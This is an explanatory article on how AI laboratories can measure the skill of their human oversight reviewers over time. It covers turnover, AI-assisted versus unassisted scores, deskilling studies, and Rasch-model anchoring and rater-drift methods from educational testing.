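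Oversight teams probably keep more of their knowledge in people than a car plant does, because writing a rule that catches every misleading answer is harder than moving a tool that causes mistakes. The closest equivalent to the plant's whiteboard is Meta's practice of tracing disagreements between reviewers and the automated judge back to ambiguous instructions.

### When departures do harm

Turnover has done more damage in other workplaces. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2022) linked nearly 50 million mobile devices to factory staffing when each was made, and identified worker turnover as a significant factor in the devices' reliability. They measured failures over four years of customers' use, so a factory that counted only defects found on its line could have missed the harm.

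Written procedures may limit the damage from turnover. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* draws on 48 months of records from the US stores of a large retail chain. Higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service, but these associations were weaker where managers kept closely to prescribed standards. Those managers may also have run their stores better in other ways.

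Some of the harm comes from losing familiar colleagues rather than skilled ones. In *Individual Experience and Experience Working Together*, Reagans, Argote and Brooks examined how long teams at a teaching hospital took to replace a joint. They separated three kinds of experience: how much each person had done, how much the hospital had done, and how much the team's members had worked together. Each contributed to the team's performance when the other two were held constant. An experienced surgeon who had just been hired would therefore bring their own experience and benefit from the hospital's, but would have to build up experience working with their new teammates.

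*The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (2015) reports a similar pattern in software teams at the technology company Wipro. The researchers counted how often team members had worked together in the previous three years and adjusted for team size. When familiarity was 50% higher, projects had 19% fewer defects and deviated 30% less from their budgets. Familiarity predicted performance better than the individual experience of the members or their managers.

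Such correlations are hard to interpret, because companies may keep successful teams together or give them easier projects. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (Chen, 2021) studied a setting where chance decided who worked with whom. Patients who need an urgent heart procedure arrive at the emergency department without warning, while hospitals set doctors' schedules weeks ahead. The same surgeon or cardiologist therefore treats some patients with familiar colleagues and others with unfamiliar ones.

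Chen compared these patients and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the doctors' shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 0.6 percentage points for one procedure and 1.2 points for the other, or 10% and 14% of the average rates. The patients also used fewer medical resources, so more intensive treatment doesn't explain the lower death rates. Individual experience didn't easily make up for a lack of shared experience. For the first procedure, the doctor performing it would have needed about four standard deviations more experience than average before shared experience stopped mattering.

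Familiarity between teammates doesn't help equally in every setting. *Surgical teams with more experience working together associated with fewer patient complications* (Zou, 2025) describes a Canadian study in which patients had fewer complications after high-risk surgery when the surgeon and anaesthetist had worked together more. But *The Impact of Surgical Team Familiarity on Length of Procedure* (2020) found that the effects of familiarity on the length of operations and hospital stays varied with the procedure, the hospital and the pair of colleagues.

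How a group communicates can also change the effect of turnover. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, gave 109 groups of four people a programming task in which each member had different specialist information. In some groups everyone could message everyone else, while in the others three members could message only a central fourth. After 30 minutes of practice, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen member in some groups of each type. The new members received the same instructions and specialist information as the people they replaced, but had not practised.

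| Effect of replacing one member | Everyone connected | One central member |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the program (average 2.0) | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Useful new features proposed (average 4.4) | −1.3 | +1.4 |

The two types of group responded differently on both measures, by more than chance would easily explain, although the harm to the fully connected groups was not statistically significant by itself. Members of the centralised groups sent the newcomer a larger share of their messages, which may be why they made better use of that person. The fully connected groups could more easily leave the newcomer out.

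The participants were mostly students who had known each other for half an hour, so the groups had little shared history to lose. *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* reports a compatible result from a simulation of longer periods, in which teams generally learned faster than hierarchies but high turnover harmed hierarchies less. A red team that expects to lose people often might therefore benefit from having one person collect findings and assign the work.

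Argote and colleagues also cite a 2007 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which groups that had replaced one member did worse than groups that had replaced nobody or everybody. The remaining members tended to ignore the newcomer's contributions and expect the newcomer to fill the departed member's role.

This matters most for oversight work that people do together, such as planning an attack on a model or settling disputed labels. An annotator who labels items alone from a written guideline has less need to know their colleagues.

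### Comparing the starting scores of successive cohorts

The car plant suggests a test for oversight teams. A laboratory can give each cohort of recruits the same items at the end of their initial training. The recruits haven't started ordinary work yet, so neither practice on the job nor easier items can explain a difference between cohorts. If later cohorts start at higher scores, the training or guidelines may have improved, provided that the laboratory didn't recruit better people.

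To check recruitment, the laboratory also needs a score from before the training. Suppose it tests three cohorts at both points:

| Cohort | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 62% | 72% | 10 points |
| May | 62% | 78% | 16 points |
| September | 68% | 84% | 16 points |

The score after training rises by six points from each cohort to the next, but for different reasons. May's recruits started no higher than January's but gained more, which suggests better training or guidelines. September's recruits gained as much as May's but started six points higher, which suggests better recruitment. With 40 recruits in each cohort and 50 items in each test, the standard error of the difference between two cohorts' gains is about two points. The increase in gains from January to May is therefore fairly convincing, but a difference of two or three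 points would not be.

Recruits must take the first test before they see the guidelines. Otherwise, a clearer guideline will raise their scores before training and look like better recruitment. The items must therefore have answers that a capable person could work out without knowing the laboratory's conventions. For example, recruits could check whether a quotation appears in the document it is supposed to come from. The two tests should use different items. Half of each cohort can take set A first and the other half set B first, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out.

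The laboratory should give recruits a new test after hiring and use that as the first score, because the entrance scores of those who passed include some good luck. It should also track recruits who drop out during training, since losing the weakest would raise the average second score. If someone leaves before the second test, the laboratory can at least compare their first score with the first scores of those who finished.

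Two cohorts with equal scores before training may still differ in ability. If a laboratory starts hiring people who learn faster but know no more on arrival, their larger gains could be mistaken for the effect of a better course. Records of each recruit's education, previous annotation work and route into the job can reveal such a shift. When cohorts arrive with different scores, comparing recruits who had the same first score is better than comparing average gains, since more able recruits may learn more from the same lesson or, on an easy test, have less room to improve.

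Recruits should take both tests without AI assistance, and the tests should contain only items whose labels are the same under the old and new guidelines. The laboratory also has to keep the items out of the course and away from veterans who might describe them to recruits.

Testing veterans on the same items and date as new recruits indicates how much accuracy the team loses when a veteran is replaced. If May's recruits start at 78% and the veterans score 79%, the loss is about one point on that person's share of the work. If the veterans score 90%, the loss is 12 points until the newcomer catches up, and a team in which newcomers do a fifth of the work will average 2.4 points less than one made up of veterans. The comparison also requires the veterans' own starting scores, because the people who stay may always have been better.

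These tests score people one at a time, so they can't detect the effect of losing familiar colleagues. For work that reviewers do together, the laboratory would also have to audit the group's output and compare groups that have just changed members with groups that have stayed intact.

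## How can better tools be told apart from better reviewers?

A laboratory can test its recruits without AI assistance, but reviewers often use it in their ordinary work. Their results then depend on the software as well as their own skill, and the laboratory may replace the software several times a year.

### Three scores

To separate people from tools, a laboratory needs three scores on comparable items. The unassisted score is what reviewers achieve without their usual AI help, the assisted score is what they achieve with it, and the tool's own score is what the AI achieves when nobody checks its answers. These invented figures show how the three can diverge:

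| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without the tool | 76% | 71% |
| Tool alone | 72% | 86% |
| Reviewers with the tool | 79% | 85% |

The reviewers' unassisted score falls by five points while their assisted score rises by six, so a laboratory that recorded only the assisted score would wrongly conclude that its reviewers had improved. By July, the laboratory would get slightly better labels from the tool alone than from reviewers using it.

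The assisted score measures the quality of the labels the laboratory receives, while the unassisted score indicates how well reviewers would cope if the tool broke down or missed something. Unassisted skill matters in oversight because the tool may have the same faults as the model under review, as Kohli's nine language models often gave the same wrong answer.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured all three scores. They gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People answered alone, then questioned a language model that they knew to be right most of the time, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. People scored 55% alone and 71% with the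 model, and the model scored 75% alone.

People ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, or 37.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin. By subtraction, they were right on about 82% of the questions that the model had got right. The assisted score combines these two figures:

assisted score = tool's accuracy × share of its right answers that people keep + tool's error rate × share of its wrong answers that people correct

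Here the assisted score is 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.375, or 71%. If the tool's accuracy rose to 90% and people kept the same share of its right answers and corrected the same share of its wrong ones, the assisted score would rise to 78% without any change in the people. That score would still be 12 points below the tool's own, because in every 100 answers people would change about 16 from right to wrong and correct about four.

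The two shares are therefore more informative about reviewers than the assisted score is. These participants in effect flagged 37.5% of the model's wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones, a net detection rate of about 0.2. That rate doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong, but it may fall if a better model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

The same arithmetic may explain a pattern that Recchia and colleagues describe from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

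### Checking an answer after seeing it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favor information that supports what one already believes. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions over several weeks. The answers were right 75% of the time. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's reasoning and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

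The list didn't help. Those who had it scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. The same thing happened with the later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it.

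Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with four to six in the assisted groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 assisted participants, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. Still, people who mostly accept the same answers will get similar scores whatever their ability, so a laboratory that replaced half its team with much weaker reviewers might see little change in its average score with AI assistance.

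Reading arguments for both answers may help reviewers. In the first experiment, half the participants read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before questioning it. They did better than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

Annotators face a similar problem when software fills in a label and asks them to confirm it. This is faster and cheaper, but Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) warn in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, that it can introduce automation bias, in which people accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In their example, a company's table gives its 2020 emissions as 533, the AI reports 523, and the annotator must say whether the AI's figure is correct. The form makes agreeing easier, because an annotator who rejects the figure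 must also enter the right one.

Schroeder and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's suggestions for annotators and found that pre-filled labels can have a large effect. A laboratory can measure how often its own reviewers accept bad suggestions by attaching wrong labels to some gold items and right labels to others. It can then count how many wrong labels the reviewers correct and how many right labels they change.

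### Whether a tool teaches, replaces or erodes skill

A tool teaches reviewers if they learn from its suggestions and do better even after losing access to it. It replaces skill if their score rises with the tool but stays the same without it. It erodes skill if they practise less, or look less carefully, and their score without the tool falls.

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search live video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five trials, found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI, but did not establish whether they would later detect more without it.

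Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off on a random schedule of dates. The study compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after it.

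| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The study included only doctors who worked in both periods, so joiners and leavers can't explain the fall. But patients in the later period were somewhat younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detection.

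Workload is harder to rule out. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Osmani also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

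Detection was lower than before even on days when the AI was on. If the tool helped and nothing else had changed, this would be surprising unless the doctors' own searching had become much worse. Busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas would lower detection whether the AI was on or off. The detection rate is the same whether a doctor misses a patient's adenomas or the patient has none, and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed.

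*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
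| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors and patients, almost nothing remained of the less experienced doctors' gain. Without that adjustment, these doctors seem to have kept more than half of it, as if they had learned from the tool. But three of the seven did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and those three had the lowest detection rates at the start. This shift in workloads alone would have raised the group's detection rate to 35.8%, even if every doctor had kept their original rate.

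They found no significant loss of skill either, though a fall of about five points is still within the margin of error for the experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues point out that researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work while those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using the tool.

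A three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), measured doctors' unassisted detection while AI was in use elsewhere in the same hospital and found no decline. The doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

Together, these studies give only weak evidence that AI erodes skill. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may reasonably shift attention to other tasks when a tool reliably handles one. The danger comes when the tool fails and nobody has kept up the old skill. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of assisted and unassisted work, and both measures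 would also suit an oversight team.

### Reviewers who use AI without saying so

An unassisted score is useful only if the reviewers worked without help. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI rater beat the human fact-checkers by almost 13 points. If similar fact-checkers secretly took 10% of their answers from an AI as good as that rater in spring and 40% in autumn, their supposedly unassisted score would rise by almost four points, even if their own skill had not changed.

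Undeclared AI use also makes a laboratory's own tool look less useful, because some of the unassisted group are using a different one. When a laboratory switches to another supplier of participants, the amount of undeclared AI use may change along with the people. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gordon and colleagues that compares how common AI agents are among participants from several online research panels.

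A ban on generative AI is hard to enforce on people who work at home. Recchia and colleagues told their freelancers not to use it while researching and required them to record their screens, but recordings take a long time to check and don't show what someone does on a phone. A laboratory could also include gold items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. A reviewer who repeatedly makes a chatbot's characteristic mistakes, but few others, has probably been using one. For the most important tests, supervised sessions on the laboratory's own computers would be safer.

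### Reviewers who won't work without AI

Some people refuse to be tested without their tools, and their absence distorts the unassisted score. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem while measuring how much AI speeds up programmers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers listed tasks they planned to do. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Reviewers' impressions of how much a tool helps them are therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

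METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that its results were unreliable because more developers were declining to take part. Even among those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

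The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. METR (2026) believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI were missing. It attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of AI, and partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The returning developers' change from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less may therefore reflect who returned and which tasks they chose, as well as better tools.

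The same selection could make an oversight team look more skilled. Suppose that without AI, five reviewers score 80% and five score 60%, while all ten score 84% with it. The unassisted average is 70%, so the tool adds 14 points. If three of the weaker reviewers then refuse the next unassisted test, the average rises to 74.3% and the tool seems to add only 9.7 points, even though neither the tool nor anyone's skill has changed. Comparing only people who took both unassisted tests would remove the false gain in skill, but would still understate how much the tool helps the whole team.

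METR has considered changes to its study design, including shorter experiments, higher pay and having researchers choose the tasks. It also considered assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but would probably drive away more of those who dislike working without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up the same piece of software. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This design can measure the gain from a better tool, but not whether people have become better or worse at working without AI.

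### Assigning the tool at random

The basic method is to randomly withhold the tool from reviewers on some items. The assisted and unassisted items will then be equally hard on average, and the same people will have judged both, so the gap between the two scores measures how much the tool helps. Changes in the unassisted score over time indicate how the reviewers' own performance is changing, provided that the unassisted items stay comparable.

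To prevent the selection that METR found, the laboratory should choose the items itself and make unassisted work a normal, paid part of everyone's job. It should decide whether a reviewer gets the tool only after they have agreed to do the work, and record any items left unfinished. Otherwise reviewers could skip the hard items whenever the tool was off, which would raise the unassisted score.

Randomising by item gives the most precise comparison for a given amount of work. But a reviewer who has just seen the tool explain an invented citation may spot the next one without help, which makes the tool look less useful. Reviewers may also save their effort for the items they review without the tool. Randomising by session, such as a morning or a day, reduces both problems, but the laboratory needs more sessions to average out differences between days.

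The laboratory must run unassisted sessions often enough to detect a decline. If ten reviewers who score about 80% each judge 50 unassisted gold items a quarter, the standard error of the change from one quarter to the next is about 2.5 points, so a five-point fall would be barely distinguishable from chance. The laboratory could combine several quarters or use more items.

Random assignment alone doesn't measure erosion, because everyone in the experiment uses the tool some of the time. If using it makes them less careful on unassisted items, the tool will appear to help more than it does. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility about the randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, which found an average gain of about eight points. A laboratory therefore needs unassisted scores from before the tool arrived, or a comparison group that has never used it.

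Updating the tool during the study also makes its effect harder to measure. Suppose the tool adds four points to reviewers' accuracy in the first half of the quarter, and a new version adds twelve in the second half. The average gain for the quarter would be eight points, which is wrong for both versions, and it would be higher if most of the assisted sessions took place after the update. The laboratory should record which version each reviewer used and calculate the gap between assisted and unassisted accuracy separately for each version.

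Even then, comparing the gap before and after the update doesn't isolate the new version's effect, because the work or the reviewers may have changed too. To isolate it, the laboratory can randomly assign sessions to the old version, the new version or no tool for a few weeks, provided the supplier keeps the old version running. Reviewers will have learned when to distrust the old version, and those habits may mislead them about the new one. Their assisted score could drop at first even if the new tool is more accurate, so the laboratory should keep measuring after the first few weeks.

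## How can scores be compared when the work gets harder or easier?

Testing reviewers without AI keeps the tool from affecting their scores, but a team that judges different outputs each month may still score higher or lower because the outputs got easier or harder. Educational testing has the same problem. Kolen (2025), in *Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods*, describes a 40-item test whose average score rises from 27 in one year to 30 in another. If the questions differ between the two years, the scores alone can't show whether the second group knew more or had easier questions.

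### How task drift moves a score

| Change in the work | Usual effect on reviewers' scores |
|---|---|
| A new model makes subtler errors | The hit rate falls |
| An automated judge takes the easy items | Accuracy falls on the items left for people |
| Defects become rarer | Precision falls, and accuracy moves towards the share of sound items passed |
| The topics change | Scores fall on unfamiliar subjects and rise on familiar ones |
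| A new guideline changes which answers are correct | Scores fall until reviewers learn the rule, or rise if it is easier to apply |

A new model can bring several of these changes at once, and one can mask another's effect on the score. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of defects and pass 90% of sound items. When 20% of items are defective, they are 88% accurate. The next model makes half as many errors, but they are subtler, and the reviewers catch only 60% of them while still passing 90% of sound items. Their accuracy falls only to 87%, although they now miss 40% of defects instead of 20%.

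Changing the grading instructions can change scores a great deal, even when the work and the grader stay the same. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had a Gemini model grade about 1,500 chatbot answers twice. The second time, Li told it to keep the top grade for flawless work and to choose the lower grade when undecided between two. The average helpfulness grade fell by 15% of the scale's range, and only 45% of the answers got the same grade both times. When Li repeated this with summaries of online posts, the average overall grade fell by 23% of the range. People may react differently to such an instruction.

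Rewording an instruction, even just to clarify it, can shift an automated judge's threshold, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). It recommends recalibrating the judge whenever the subject area, rubric, response format or model generation changes. A laboratory could sensibly retest its human reviewers whenever these change, too.

An item's simple properties are a poor guide to its difficulty. For example, tweet length was only weakly related to agreement in the Setswana study by Abdulmumin and colleagues.

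### Skill and difficulty on one scale

Testers separate people's ability from the difficulty of the questions with item-response models. The simplest is the Rasch model, which for a reviewer becomes:

log-odds of a correct judgement = reviewer's skill − item's difficulty

The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. A reviewer is right 50% of the time when skill equals difficulty, 73% when skill is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

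This scale is useful because the same gain in skill raises accuracy by more percentage points on some items than on others. A gain of 0.27 raises accuracy from 50% to 57% on hard items, from 80% to 84% on easier ones, and from 90% to 92% on very easy ones. Someone comparing percentage points might wrongly conclude that the reviewers had learned most about the hard items.

The Rasch model fits oversight work imperfectly. In the model, accuracy falls towards zero as items get harder, but a reviewer who guesses between two labels is right about half the time however hard the item is. Some versions add a floor to allow for guessing. A reviewer who becomes stricter will also do better on defects and worse on sound items, so it is best to do the calculation separately for the two kinds of item. If the log-odds of a correct judgement rise by as much on defects as they fall on sound items, only the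 reviewer's threshold has moved.

### Severe and lenient reviewers

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, adds the harshness of the person giving the grade. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to people's grades of AI output:

log-odds of grade k rather than k − 1 = output's quality − criterion's difficulty − reviewer's severity − threshold for grade k

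The criterion might be accuracy or coherence, and the threshold reflects how hard it is to get from one grade to the next. In this version each reviewer has their own thresholds, which helps identify those who avoid the ends of the scale.

Suppose there are only two grades, "approve" and "reject", and the criterion's difficulty and the threshold are both zero. An output of quality 1 has a 73% chance of approval from a reviewer with severity 0 and a 50% chance from one with severity 1. If severe reviewers replace lenient ones, the AI system will seem to get worse. An analyst can estimate severity without gold labels by comparing reviewers with one another, but severity isn't the same as error, and the comparison doesn't show which reviewers are right.

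The meaning of "severe" also depends on what the scale measures. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to hate speech, severe raters are those less likely to call a comment hateful. On a similar scale for defects, the most severe reviewer would be the one who flags the fewest defects.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a method that copied an article's first three sentences. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After adjustment for the raters' habits, two models trained on human feedback ranked above every other source, including the human writers. The top-ranked model had been graded by unusually harsh raters. The new ranking is tentative because the researchers fitted their statistical model separately for each source,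 and the resulting scales may not share a zero point.

The method also needs overlap in what reviewers grade. If departing reviewers graded only the old outputs and their replacements grade only the new ones, nobody can tell whether lower scores come from a harsher team or a worse AI system.

The standard many-facet model assumes that each rater's severity stays constant and that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes these assumptions. It lets raters' ability to tell levels of quality apart change gradually through learning or fatigue, and it lets a grade depend on the case the rater judged just before. A laboratory could more simply estimate each reviewer's severity separately for each quarter, as long as something connects the quarters.

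### Using common items to link two dates

In the Rasch model, a reviewer's expected score depends only on the differences between their skill and the items' difficulty. If every reviewer gained a unit of skill and every item became a unit harder, expected scores would stay the same. Fitting the model separately to the January and July data therefore gives two scales with unrelated zero points.

The laboratory can connect the scales with an anchor set, a fixed set of items that reviewers judge on both dates. This is better than using the reviewers who stayed as the link, which would mean assuming that their skill hadn't changed, the very thing the laboratory wants to find out. Educational testers use anchors when different groups take different tests. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to software for comparing tests, explains that this method assumes the anchor captures all the difference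 in ability between the groups.

For an oversight team, the procedure is:

1. On the first date, have reviewers judge the anchor set, and estimate how hard each anchor item is.
2. On the second date, have them judge the same items. Keep the difficulties fixed and estimate the reviewers' skill from their new answers.
3. Have auditors settle the labels of a sample of live items, meaning ordinary current work. Combine the reviewers' accuracy on these items with their estimated skill to calculate how hard live work has become.

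Suppose accuracy on live items falls from 80% to 75%, while accuracy on an equally hard anchor set rises from 80% to 84%.

| | First date (log-odds) | Second date (log-odds) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | 80% (1.39) | 84% (1.66) | +0.27 |
| Live items | 80% (1.39) | 75% (1.10) | −0.29 |

The anchor items are as hard as before, so the reviewers' skill has risen by about 0.27. On live items, the change in log-odds equals the change in skill minus the change in difficulty. Live items have therefore become harder by about 0.27 − (−0.29) = 0.56. If the reviewers had not improved, their live accuracy would have fallen to about 70%.

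The gain of 0.27 is for the whole team and may have come from recruitment. To check whether members learned, the laboratory has to compare the answers that continuing members gave to the anchor items on the two dates.

Estimating a change in skill reliably takes many answers. If ten reviewers each judge 50 anchor items on each date, the standard error of the change is about 0.17, so a rise of 0.27 could easily be due to chance. If each judges 200 items per date, the standard error is about 0.08.

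This short calculation also treats the items in each set as equally hard. If reviewers had started at 95% accuracy on half the anchor items and 65% on the other half, the same rise in average accuracy from 80% to 84% would have required a skill gain of about 0.31. Fitting the model item by item avoids this error.

Rerunning a standard significance test after every anchor result often produces a false alarm. Li used anchors with fixed human labels to monitor an automated judge. In simulations with chatbot answers, the repeated standard test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for a test designed for continuous checking. That test's ability to detect a real change depended on the number of anchors. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five live items, it detected a switch to another version of the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors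 and one check for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only four.

### Old scripts and new raters

Testing organisations check for rater drift, a change over time in how harshly people mark, by having current raters re-mark a sample of old scripts. This is called trend scoring. Because the scripts are the same, a consistent difference in the marks comes from the raters.

In *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, Liao, Wang and Cao (2019) studied two versions of an American licensing test for educators. The test had 80 multiple-choice questions and seven questions requiring written answers, for a maximum of 113 or 114 points. New scorers marked the written answers of 532 earlier test takers on version A and 547 on version B, mixed in with those of current test takers.

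| Average total score | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test takers, original scorers | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| Same test takers, new scorers | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| Later test takers, new scorers | 83.8 | 82.9 |

The new scorers lowered the average by 0.84 points on version A and raised it by 0.72 on version B. Under the original marks, later test takers on version A seemed 1.4 points weaker than earlier ones, but the gap fell to about 0.5 points once the new scorers had marked both groups. On version B, an apparent improvement of 1.7 points shrank to 0.9.

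These shifts are small compared with the maximum score, but written answers made up only 30% of the total. Liao and colleagues explain that a discrepancy of more than half a point counts as large on this test because it tends to change the score candidates receive. They also found that having one scorer re-mark each answer instead of two gave similar results for most test takers, so the check can take fairly little work. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Equating Designs for Constructed-Response Tests in Large-Scale Assessments* compared four ways of linking two tests and found by far the largest bias when written answers served as anchors but nobody re-marked them.

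Some programmes re-mark answers many years later. In 2020, raters for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a long-running survey of American pupils, re-marked 1,000 answers from 2012 to each of three reading questions for nine-year-olds. *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*, published by the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), reports that the new marks exactly matched the old ones for 77%, 93% and 83% of the answers. NCES generally wants this agreement to be within 8 or 10 percentage points, depending on the question, of the agreement among raters in the earlier assessment.

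However, an agreement rate doesn't show whether the marks differ in a consistent direction. A rate of 77% could reflect random differences or raters who had all become harsher, so a laboratory should also compare the average marks.

Well-run programmes can keep drift small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes how Palermo, Bunch and Ridge used answers that experts had already marked to track the marking of a school assessment from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, while raters became slightly harsher on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly harsher on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

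AI laboratories may see more drift than testing companies do. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that testing companies use large pools of highly trained raters, many of whom do the work for years, while AI projects often hire people from crowdsourcing platforms or for temporary assignments.

A laboratory that copies trend scoring has to choose the old work carefully. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the mix of scripts can make raters seem harsher or more lenient when they have not changed. Suppose reviewers flag 80% of defects and 20% of sound items, and 200 of 1,000 old outputs are defective. The reviewers flag 320 outputs, half of which are sound. The laboratory then picks 100 flagged outputs and 100 approved ones, and the reviewers judge them again, making new mistakes independently of the old ones. Because of regression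 to the mean, they will flag only about 74 of the 200, down from 100, although their standard has not changed.

Taking a random sample of all the old outputs avoids the problem. If the laboratory wants equal numbers of flagged and approved outputs, it can use the comparison that Donoghue and Sgammato recommend. The laboratory takes the outputs that one reviewer flagged in January and compares a second reviewer's January verdicts with today's verdicts, then does the same for the approved outputs. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, this method worked and the usual comparison of old and new totals did not.

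Mixing old and new outputs in random order also helps. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* notes that a shift in an annotator's standard then affects every group of items alike, so it distorts comparisons between groups less than it distorts absolute rates.

### When reviewers remember the anchors

Suppose a team's skill has not changed, but its members remember the correct answers to a fifth of the anchor items. They get all of those right and 80% of the rest, and so score 84%. This is the same rise as in the worked example, so the laboratory would credit them with a false gain of 0.27. It would also conclude that live work had become harder by 0.56, rather than the true 0.29. If the reviewers remember only their own earlier answers, they may repeat their old mistakes, which would hide real learning.

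The laboratory should therefore hide anchor items among ordinary work, as Meta does with some of its gold items, according to Luo and Gao. The hidden items have to look current, because reviewers will recognise an output that mentions last year's news or a retired model. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that secure testing programmes publish what their tests cover but not the questions or answers, and the laboratory can do the same.

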